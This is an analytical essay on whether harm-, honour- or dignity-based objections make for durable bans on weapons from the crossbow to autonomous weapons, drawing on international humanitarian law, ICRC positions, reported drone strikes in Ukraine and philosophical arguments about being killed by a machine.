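# Dignity and harm as grounds for banning weapons, from the crossbow to autonomous weapons

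## What are the two kinds of objection, and how can their survival be judged?

Weapon bans forbid a particular means of fighting without forbidding war itself. The medieval Church condemned the crossbow, and states have since written treaties against poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. Since 2013 governments have argued about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. People who want such bans have never agreed on what makes a weapon objectionable. Some point to countable harm, such as civilians killed or soldiers left with untreatable wounds. Others hold that a way of killing can be wrong however few people it kills, because it disgraces the killer or denies the victim the respect owed to a person.

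In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that campaigners against autonomous weapons were wrong to lead with the claim that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Rosert and Sauer, who want a ban themselves, thought the claim was true. Who counts as a civilian depends heavily on context, and they doubted that programmers could translate the idea into software. But they worried that the campaigners' argument would fail if programmers managed it.

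Better sensors and software might one day give a machine something like a commander's awareness of the battlefield. They call this a "technological fix" and rate it unlikely but not impossible. If it happens, the objection no longer applies, because the machine no longer has the defect. Opponents of a ban were already making this point in 2019, and it repeatedly drew supporters into hypothetical disputes about future machines. An argument about civilians can also lead governments to settle for less than a ban, for instance by allowing the weapons only on the high seas or inside marked "kill boxes" where they expect no civilians.

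Rosert and Sauer also had a moral reason. If killing machines are objectionable only because they may hit civilians, then a machine that hits only soldiers is acceptable. They rejected that conclusion because soldiers have dignity too. They wanted campaigners to lead with the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, whoever the target is and however accurate the machine. They thought this argument was both morally stronger and more durable.

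The durability claim is a forecast, and the precedents in their article don't obviously support it. They say campaigners won the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), bombs that scatter many small bomblets, with the argument they want to demote, by persuading governments that the weapons kill civilians indiscriminately. They name no weapon that states have banned on grounds of dignity. As evidence of public appeal, they cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI, but those figures don't show why people object. Their advice therefore leaves open which reasons for objecting to weapons have produced lasting limits, and which have changed what armies do.

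### Harm, honour and dignity

A harm-based objection rests on injury, death or suffering that one could in principle measure and compare with the alternatives. For example, the landmine campaign presented mines as weapons that "cannot distinguish between a soldier and an innocent civilian", in the words of the political scientist Richard Price, quoted by Rosert and Sauer. Anyone can test that claim by counting the soldiers and civilians who step on mines.

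An honour-based objection is that using the weapon disgraces the user or breaks the code of fighters. For example, an officer might refuse to poison an enemy's well because he considers poisoning work for a murderer, regardless of how many people would drink the water.

A dignity-based objection is that the way a weapon kills denies its victim the respect owed to a person, again whatever the number of deaths. In Rosert and Sauer's version, an autonomous weapon reduces the person it kills, soldier or civilian, to "a data point". (Philosophers dispute whether it does, and what dignity means here.)

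Honour concerns the killer and dignity the victim, but the same speaker can move from one to the other, as Rosert and Sauer do. To the objection that a dead person is dead whatever did the killing, they reply that a death nobody meaningfully decided on is arbitrary. They add that the difference matters even more to the society doing the killing, which would no longer have any soldiers burdened by what they had done. This worry about what a way of fighting does to the people who fight seems closer to honour than to dignity. Old sources also mix the two, so one has to check which concern people voiced.

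### The law that the objections appeal to

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and its first formal agreement against a particular weapon dates from 1868. In 1863 the Russian military authorities invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a modified version of 1867 exploded on contact with soft substances, so it could go off inside a human body. The Russian cabinet then proposed that an international military commission meet in St Petersburg to consider banning these bullets.

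In the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the commission reasons that the only legitimate aim of states at war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do so. It concludes that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go beyond this aim and are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. The signatories accordingly renounced, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that explodes or carries fulminating or inflammable substances.

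The important word is "uselessly". The signatories accepted disabling men in large numbers but objected to suffering that brought no military advantage, which can be judged only by comparing the exploding bullet with an ordinary one. Their reasoning is based on harm, weighed against military advantage. Lawyers now call this ground unnecessary suffering, and it bars weapons that injure combatants more than military purposes require. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, describes the principle as customary, which means that it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. *Principle Superfluous Injury Unnecessary Suffering* (2021) acknowledges that most writers want to reduce the declaration to this principle but resists doing so, and the phrase "laws of humanity" does leave room for more than a comparison of wounds.

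The rule against unnecessary suffering protects soldiers, while the rule of distinction protects civilians by allowing attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Some weapons break the rule of distinction by their nature. Rosert and Sauer write that lawyers may deem a weapon indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military object or confine its effects to one, or if armies could aim it that way but typically don't. This last criterion complicates the idea of a technological fix, because it makes a weapon's standing depend on how armies use it as well as on how accurate it is.

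The Martens Clause applies to cases that no treaty covers. The Russian diplomat and jurist Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock between great and lesser powers over how much authority an occupying army should have. Under the 1977 wording, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause's legal force is unsettled. Some experts think it merely restates customary law, some consider it a source of law in its own right, and others use it to interpret other rules.

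Human Rights Watch, writing with a Harvard law clinic, used the clause to bring dignity into the law. It argued that autonomous weapons could not respect human dignity even if they could adequately protect human life, because a machine cannot appreciate the value of what it destroys. Rosert and Sauer thought this approach was worth trying but feared that a controversial clause would draw campaigners back into legal argument, when the point about dignity does not need to be put in legal terms.

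Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty run from Geneva. The CCW is a framework treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. According to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, it has 128 states parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

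The review conference of November 2026 illustrates this. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the majority that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another through Friday night. By half past three on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the conference ended by deciding to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. States now have two years to suggest rules, which may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

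Other states have got round such a block before. Talks on landmines and on cluster munitions both started in the CCW, and when they failed, like-minded governments negotiated treaties elsewhere. Failure in the CCW is therefore weak evidence that an objection lacks influence, because it may mean only that one or two powerful states reject it.

There is no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon either. The most widely accepted one, which the United States and the ICRC both use, is functional and covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. Using that definition, Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2019 that such weapons already existed, citing the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch had written that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. They probably differed in part because Human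 Rights Watch used a vaguer threshold, defining these weapons by the absence of "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real judgement over each use of force. By November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, was saying that armies were deploying the technology on the battlefield.

The dignity-based objection applies to anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people rather than objects. The Harpy homes in on radars, and destroying an empty radar station violates no one's dignity. A harm-based objection can apply to both kinds of weapon, since a missile aimed at a radar can still hit a house.

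### How an objection fails

An objection to a weapon can fail in three ways. It can be refuted, if its factual claim turns out to be false or engineers make it false. It can be outweighed, if people grant that it is true but decide that something else matters more. Or it can be disregarded, if people publicly accept it and use the weapon anyway. Objections based on harm, honour and dignity are not equally vulnerable to these failures.

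Harm-based objections are the most open to refutation, because they are claims about the world. If a new weapon wounds fewer civilians than the old one, anyone who objected to it on grounds of harm now has a reason to want it. These objections can also be outweighed, since the test of unnecessary suffering weighs an injury against a military purpose. They have some protection against disregard, because somebody can publish the casualty figures.

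No casualty figure can refute a dignity-based objection. This is what Rosert and Sauer mean when they call it more resilient to "consequentialist challenges", that is, to arguments from results. But it could still be outweighed, since someone might agree that death by algorithm is an indignity and still choose it if it spares a village. Rosert and Sauer try to rule this out by calling the delegation of the decision to kill *mala in se*, wrong in itself, and unacceptable under any circumstances. That does rule it out, but if machines ever killed more carefully than humans, anyone who held to the rule would have to accept additional civilian deaths. Rosert and Sauer don't discuss this trade-off. In practice, the larger danger may be that governments ignore the objection, since an affront to dignity adds no deaths that they have to explain.

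Honour-based objections depend on fighters sharing a code. They can fade even if no one refutes them and nothing outweighs them, when an army fills with recruits who never held the code or fights an enemy it does not regard as party to the code.

Rosert and Sauer's case for durability, then, is mostly about whether an objection can be refuted. It gives campaigners little evidence about whether an objection will be disregarded. That evidence has to come from weapons that armies had good reason to use.

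### Testing a ban by how people break it

Durability is how well a norm holds when the weapon becomes useful, a war begins or a state breaks the rule. Influence is how much an objection changes states' laws, purchases and actions.

1. The ground that people stated when they adopted it. Stated grounds are not always motives, but an objection that nobody raised at the time has a poor claim to the credit.
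2. The measured harm, next to that of weapons which stayed legal. If the forbidden weapon was no crueller than the permitted ones, harm alone does not explain the ban.
3. Obedience when the weapon was useful. Giving up a useless weapon costs nothing. Fear of retaliation can also pass for principle. The duty in the 1868 declaration lapsed as soon as a state outside it joined the war, so the signatories promised restraint only to those who had promised it back.
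4. What violators said: whether they denied the act, excused it, or declared the rule itself mistaken.

How violators describe a breach matters, because a breach doesn't have to weaken a ban. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, the political scientists Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) describe norms as shared expectations about how one ought to behave, which draw their force mainly from people's acceptance of the obligation and only secondarily from enforcement. If the United States breaks the ban on torture but defends the act as a valid exemption, or if other states condemn it, the norm may become stronger, because both the excuse and the condemnation presuppose the rule. A norm is eroding when breaches become widespread and people stop describing them as breaches.

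Denial is also evidence of stigma, the shared condemnation that damages the standing of a state that uses a weapon, even if it has signed no treaty. A government that lies about having used a weapon expects others to mind, but the lie doesn't show that the government itself thinks using it was wrong.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann separate disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. A state that lays mines but argues that its devices fall outside a treaty's definition is disputing application. A state that says the ban was a mistake is disputing validity, which is the more dangerous challenge. Disputes over application can make a norm clearer. After a cyclone struck Myanmar, the French foreign minister invoked the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should step in when a government massively fails to protect its people from atrocities. Other governments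 rejected this use, which established that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters.

Later work largely supports this distinction. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, find that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their validity and to stay robust when the dispute is over application, provided that the dispute does not become permanent. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, report that the American challenge to the torture ban after 2001 did not spread to other states. They also warn that an argument about application can conceal a deeper attack or gradually weaken the norm. A government could keep publicly supporting a weapons ban while narrowing its definition until it covered none of the government's own weapons. Other scholars are more pessimistic. Some hold that any public challenge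 reduces a norm's standing, and others that norms start to decay when breaches go unpunished.

We therefore can't judge a norm only by what states say, but their actions can mislead too. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give the example of the ban on commercial whaling, which involved the same kinds of argument as weapons bans. Campaigners cited uncertain whale stocks, which scientists can count, but also the intelligence of whales and the cruelty of the hunt. The International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped altogether, partly because of American threats of trade sanctions. The whaling states then moved from disputing how the ban applied to disputing whether there should be one. Anyone who had judged the norm in 1989 by obedience alone would have thought it secure.

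## Do harm-based objections to autonomous weapons fail as machines improve?

Rosert and Sauer warned that a technological fix could undermine one objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Opponents make other claims about harm, and better engineering would not affect them all in the same way.

One harm-based objection is that autonomous weapons endanger civilians because of how they find targets. Once someone switches the weapon on, its sensors look for anything that matches a target profile, a general description such as the shape of a tank or the heat of its engine. That may work for tanks, but in many wars fighters wear no uniform and look like civilians, so a profile broad enough to match them will match some civilians too.

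Recognising soldiers isn't enough either, since IHL forbids attacks on those who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or wounds have left them defenceless. A weapon that identified uniforms perfectly would still kill these soldiers unless it could also detect that they had stopped fighting. Even a weapon that usually makes these distinctions correctly may do things its users did not foresee, and they cannot limit its effects when it does.

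The best-known reply comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that human soldiers shoot civilians out of fear, take revenge for dead friends and see the threats they expect to see. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It feels no anger, and it can combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin proposed adding software, which he called an ethical governor, to check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that failed. He argues that robots need not be perfect, because using them would save civilian lives if they broke the law less often than soldiers do. He has therefore supported a moratorium until machines reach that standard, and opposed a permanent ban.

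Arkin's argument is hard to answer for anyone who objects only to wrongful deaths, because he also judges weapons by the wrongful deaths they cause. But emotion is only one cause of unlawful killing. Commanders sometimes order it, and a robot without fear or anger would still carry out the order. Robots also lack mercy. The ICRC (2021) points out that people may decide not to use force even when the law allows it, and that handing the decision to a machine removes this possibility.

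### What a commander can know at activation

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, focuses on the person who activates the weapon. Only people have duties under IHL, so a person has to decide whether an attack is lawful. Someone firing an ordinary weapon makes that decision about a particular target, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose who or what will set it off and probably won't know when or where it will strike. Activation is therefore the last moment at which anyone can apply the law.

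The ICRC concludes from this that each strike is an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but the ICRC has a precedent in the CCW's rules on mines, several of which start to apply when someone lays the mine. On this view, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

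A commander can sometimes manage this when the targets are objects. An enemy submarine remains a military objective from one hour to the next, and a merchant ship is unlikely to match its sonar signature. Utility trucks are much harder, because a truck that carried soldiers in the morning may look exactly like one carrying a fleeing family in the afternoon. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, radars and tanks.

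People are harder still to classify, because their legal status can change within seconds and often depends on their intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. The law still protects him from attack if he wants to sell them, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy. A sensor would detect the same movements in both cases.

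States have not agreed on a signal for surrender. Some, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as an offer to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder a rifle. The law protects wounded soldiers whether they lie still, thrash in pain or crawl towards the enemy's lines to get help.

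The ICRC also points to the rule in international humanitarian law against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that used weapons unable to recognise surrender or helplessness might break this rule, depending on how it used them. The danger is greatest with swarms, because several drones could strike the same field in turn and kill people whom the first had only wounded.

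The ICRC says that judgements about people cannot be reduced to numbers that programmers could put into a target profile. This fits software that follows written rules better than it fits machine learning, in which a system finds its own patterns in thousands of examples. If a trained system recognised surrender as reliably as an infantryman does, a commander could reasonably expect its strikes to be lawful without knowing whom it would hit. The ICRC's point about quarter would not apply to such a system either. The ICRC's reasoning about activation therefore depends partly on a forecast that machines will stay bad at interpreting people's behaviour. If the forecast is wrong, the ICRC is left with the principle that a human being should make the legal judgement, which does not depend on how many people die.

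### Better recognition, less predictability

However, trained systems make prediction a problem again. The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful, if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. Launching one would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is most worried about systems that go on learning after activation and about swarms, whose combined behaviour may emerge only in use. At best, a commander could know the probabilities of the different things a swarm might do.

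Uncertainty about what a weapon will hit is not enough to condemn it. A gunner has only a rough idea of where a shell will land, but knows that shells scatter around the point of aim. A trained system, however, can fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person, and the enemy will search for such scenes. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and decoys among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

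Answering one objection can strengthen another. Nobody can list every form surrender takes, so engineers would almost certainly have to train a system to recognise it, and training makes the system harder to explain. Arkin's supporters can answer that nobody can fully explain a soldier either, and that armies rely on training and experience to decide whom to trust. That is a fair reply, but ten thousand drones running the same software would share the same blind spot, whereas soldiers differ from one another.

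### Comparing people with people

The ICRC's 2021 paper rejects Arkin's comparison of humans with machines, because people launch autonomous weapons just as they launch ordinary ones. It argues for comparing the effects of people using ordinary weapons against targets they choose with the effects of people using autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. A careless or vengeful commander who gets autonomous weapons is still careless or vengeful, and still decides where to send them and what they should look for.

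This seems to be the right comparison, but it doesn't settle the matter in the ICRC's favour. The ICRC says, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons make an attack's effects harder to anticipate and limit, and that they weaken precision because users know less about the eventual target. But a drone pilot who picks out one man on a screen knows which man the drone will hit and may still be wrong about who he is. An autonomous weapon could strike the right kind of target more often even though its user knew less about each strike.

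Comparing autonomous weapons with people who have equally good sensors helps the ICRC answer another argument. Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) describes experts who think armies should eventually have to put AI in their weapons, because a shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. But a weapon whose target a person had chosen could also carry a camera and AI, and abort the strike if a child walked into view. So letting a weapon choose its own target would be justified only if it did better than a person with equally good sensors. The ICRC also thinks the duty to take precautions under IHL may require an army to choose a weapon that lets someone intervene before the strike, if using one is feasible.

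Jamming weakens this reply. Armies want autonomy partly because the enemy can jam the link between a pilot and a drone, after which nobody can intervene. In that case the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon may be artillery, which kills many civilians.

### What armies have done so far

Reports from Ukraine, where both sides are testing these weapons, show how far armies have gone with them but do not include the error rates that would decide the question.

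The ICRC says that armies already use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and almost always with a person supervising. In Ukraine, both armies use AI widely for the last stretch of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, says that these systems do not usually find, select and engage targets on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly reported in June 2025 that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell targets apart.

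The best-documented exception is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer, operators sent a drone towards a particular petrol station and let it choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall on the way and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, sets out the evidence that no pilot was involved. The drones had no antennas, and a group of about six flew without transmitting any radio signals. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside the drone that struck the city, and they said its code showed which targets the makers had trained it to recognise. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story. Nvidia confirmed the model of the computers that reporters photographed, but these came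 from other drones. The evidence for autonomy is strong, though outsiders have not checked all of it.

A navigation error seems to have killed these people. A better machine would have avoided the wall and flown on to the propane tanks of a petrol station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming the drones at civilian objects like these, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, the main failure to distinguish civilian from military targets happened when people chose what the drone should target, and better machine vision would not have corrected it. The drone was also not an anti-personnel weapon, since its targets were propane tanks.

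The evidence that autonomous weapons have hunted people is much weaker. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test of autonomous drones two years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats his account as fact, saying that ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." His company has not repeated the test. The Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially fields no such weapons.

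Kokhanovskyy was describing his own industry's product, so the claim needs better support than his word. If it is true, the test came close to what the ICRC warns of when it discusses quarter, because a Russian soldier who dropped his rifle in that field would have had nobody to surrender to.

Other accounts have less evidence behind them. A pro-war Russian channel alleges that Ukrainian drones steer towards faces and body heat, but Litnarovych, in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, says nobody has independently verified this. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, but Meduza knew of no reported deaths.

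When the UN and the ICRC jointly appealed for new rules on 25 August 2026, news reports conflicted on whether autonomous weapons had already been used in battle. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) quoted the ICRC's Laurent Gisel as saying that armies already used them on the battlefield, while experts knew of no confirmed use directly against people. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use. Gisel's account matches the ICRC's own paper, which describes use against objects.

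Claims about accuracy also need care. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukrainian developer Azhnyuk says that a computer-guided system can see a target sooner than a person and be more agile. He was discussing drones that intercept other drones, which do not have to recognise a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that such a system did not exist yet.

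### Harm per strike and total harm

Even if autonomous weapons come to make fewer errors than humans, as Arkin forecasts, they could still cause more harm if armies use them more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army carries out 1,000 strikes with piloted drones, and 10 per cent hit someone they should not have hit. If autonomous drones halve the error rate but the army carries out more than 2,000 strikes, it will make more of these errors than before.

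| Invented case | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Autonomous drones, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Autonomous drones, three times as many strikes | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |

If a weapon's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent while the number of strikes rises from 1,000 to 3,000, each strike is half as likely to hit the wrong people, but the number of wrongful strikes rises from 100 to 150. The total would have stayed at 100 with 2,000 strikes. In general, total harm falls only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. At an error rate of 1 per cent, there could be 10,000 strikes before the total passed 100. A large enough improvement in accuracy could therefore reduce total harm even as the number of strikes grows.

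Whether the machines reduce harm also depends on how many missions the army would have flown without them. If it would have flown all 3,000 with pilots, it would have made 300 wrongful strikes, and the machines halved the harm. If it would have flown only 1,000, the machines increased the harm.

There are good reasons to expect more strikes. According to the 2021 ICRC paper, taking operators out of individual strikes lets armies use more weapons with fewer people. Pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to Kramer, and the computers that could replace them cost a few hundred dollars each. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports the former minister's view that only armies with cheap, intelligent, mass-produced weapons will survive.

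The law isn't well suited to limiting the total harm from many strikes. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the ICRC says that commanders must assess each strike separately unless several form part of one limited operation. An army could therefore launch 3,000 strikes that were each lawful without anyone having to judge the total civilian harm.

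### What a technological fix would leave

Better machines would remove some of the harm-based case. Engineers can reduce errors such as mistaking a civilian for a soldier or flying into a wall, and there is no reason to think that machines must always be worse at these tasks than tired and frightened people. Recognising surrender and wounds is harder, but engineers can reduce those errors too. As Rosert and Sauer feared, campaigners who rest their case on such errors will have a weaker argument as machines improve.

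Better machines would reduce unpredictability but not eliminate it. Testing can show how often a system fails in conditions its makers anticipated, but an enemy will try to create conditions they didn't. The ICRC also mentions unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, which neither side can test in advance.

The risk of escalation hardly depends on accuracy. Fedorov expects battles between autonomous drones, in which each side's machines would respond to the other's faster than a commander could follow. A weapon that correctly identified an enemy warship during a stand-off and sank it might start a war without making any error of distinction.

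The scale of the harm could grow as machines improve, since an army has more reason to buy and launch a weapon that works. A lower error rate also does not protect soldiers who are lawful targets, and wider use would kill more of them.

These surviving objections support limits on how many strikes a weapon may carry out, over what area and for how long. The ICRC recommends limits of this kind for the autonomous weapons it would still allow. The objections give much less support to the rules campaigners most want, such as one that forbids a small, accurate weapon from ever choosing a human target. Someone who wants that prohibition even if the machines become reliable has to show that being killed in this way is wrong in itself.

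## Is being killed by a machine an affront to dignity?

Suppose a machine makes no mistakes and kills an enemy soldier whom the law allows the other side to kill. According to Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), it isn't clear that the soldier has a right to life, since his enemies may kill him at any time. He may still have a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely, which the essay treats as a matter of dignity. Similarly, a prisoner facing lawful execution has lost his right to life, but the state must still kill him humanely.

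Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, posed two questions in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do. The second, "Should they do it?", remains open even if they can. Those who answer no to the second question agree that human dignity is the reason, but they mean different things by it.

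### The arguments for the objection

Heyns starts from the idea that each person has a claim to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual. An autonomous weapon cannot treat anyone that way. The people who build and activate it decide in advance how it will respond to a type of target, and nobody then considers the particular person who matches. That person becomes part of "the 0's and 1's of the digital code". Stop Killer Robots traces the same complaint to civilian software that sorts people into profiles and makes decisions on that basis. Heyns compares the weapon to a mandatory death sentence, which many lawyers consider a violation of the right to life because the legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and no judge can weigh the individual case.

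Heyns, like the ICRC, also objects that a machine cannot show mercy by choosing to spare someone whom the law allows it to kill. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns accepts that few people under attack ever get such a chance, but he thinks the hope of being spared matters and that a machine takes that hope away.

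Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helps lead the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that a death without a human decision is arbitrary. Heyns and Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, both report the argument, which has four steps:

1. The law of war allows killing only on the basis of a considered human judgement.
2. People cannot delegate a power they do not have, and nobody has the power to kill without thinking about it.
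3. A machine does not deliberate.
4. So when a machine chooses whom to kill, the death is arbitrary, and the right to life is a right against arbitrary killing.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which no treaty states. Asaro infers it from the kind of rules the law contains. To decide whether a civilian has become a lawful target, for example, a soldier must judge whether the civilian's acts do enough harm, cause it directly and are meant to help one side. Unlike the rules of chess, these rules need interpretation. That is good evidence that the drafters had human readers in mind, but they had no other kind of reader to consider. Dan Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, complains that Heyns offers little support for a similar claim.

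One could also argue that killing by computer is the least arbitrary kind, because a computer treats like cases alike. Heyns replies that the same case seldom occurs twice in war, and that consistency is not good in itself, since genocide is also consistent.

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that anything we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at them as a subject, someone who could recognise that it was aimed at them. Killing an enemy can meet this standard if the killer attends to what makes the enemy a fair target. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, nobody relates to the victim in this way, and in some sense nobody decides whether the victim should live or die.

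Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013) give the shortest argument, which comes from Immanuel Kant's rule never to treat a rational being merely as a thing. A machine that kills someone by accident does not insult anyone, but to program a machine to kill someone, they write, is to treat a rational being "as if it were merely an object". Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, illustrates the intuition with a university that buys a derelict building full of diseased rats. Most of us would happily send in a robot to exterminate the rats, but many of us would recoil if the building contained people, even if the robot would kill exactly the people a soldier would have killed.

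### Five hard cases

A landmine kills whoever steps on it. No one chose to kill that person, who had no way to surrender. All these arguments therefore seem to count against landmines, which is not a problem for the arguments, because most states have outlawed mines that target people. Heyns, however, gives a harm-based reason for banning them. He says that someone could conceivably use a mine lawfully, but that the risk of abuse is high enough to justify a ban.

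Artillery is a harder case for Heyns. A gunner shelling a trench does not see the men in it, and they cannot appeal to him for mercy. If dying without any chance of mercy is an affront to dignity, gunners have been committing it for centuries, and the argument would rule out far more than Heyns wants. Asaro's argument fits artillery better, because an officer decides to shell a particular trench at a particular time. Heyns relies on the same point elsewhere, when he says that a human must deliberate somewhere in the process leading to an attack, though not over every shot.

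Sparrow considers an objection to his own view. An officer who fires a missile at coordinates almost certainly doesn't know whom it will kill. If she can still stand in a relation of respect to those people, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon presumably can too. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in their 2016 reply *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, conclude that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". Sparrow notes that the comparison could either make autonomous weapons seem more acceptable or make people uneasy about missiles.

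Sparrow also answers that the more complex a machine's decisions are, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its user's intention. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins reply that they doubt a machine could break the link between user and victim unless it were a full moral agent, in which case it could itself respect the person it was about to kill.

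Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but armies treat it as a crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow thinks the public's revulsion at killer robots shows a similar understanding, so a commander who uses them expresses disrespect whatever she privately feels. This version explains why missiles are acceptable and autonomous weapons are not, but it makes the wrong depend on public opinion. Sparrow concedes that using the weapons could stop being disrespectful if people got used to them, as they did to artillery and submarines.

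The cruel human killer presents the opposite problem. A soldier who shoots a lawful target out of hatred has made a human decision, and his victim could in theory have begged for mercy. Asaro's premises give no grounds for condemning him. Saxon quotes a veteran of the Somme who said that his comrades had to kill Germans coming out of their trenches with their hands up. Defenders of the dignity objection can say that the hateful soldier violates dignity too, and Heyns does say so of massacres. But they also need to explain why being killed by a machine that feels nothing is as bad as being killed by a man who feels contempt.

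Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine that cannot kill for the right reasons cannot kill for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers acted from evil motives, a concern for motives would favour machines. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in the military journal The Strategy Bridge, similarly suggests that dehumanising war might not be bad if it made war less cruel.

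In the last case, a machine acts on a commander's specific order. Heyns imagines an enemy leader in a building with civilians. The law might allow an air force to flatten the building, but a small weapon could instead go in, identify him and kill only him. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch. But if the leader raised his hands, a machine that could not recognise surrender would kill him anyway. The weapon is therefore acceptable under Heyns's argument about individual consideration but not under his argument about mercy. It is also unacceptable under a literal reading of Johnson and Axinn's sentence, since somebody programmed it to kill a human being.

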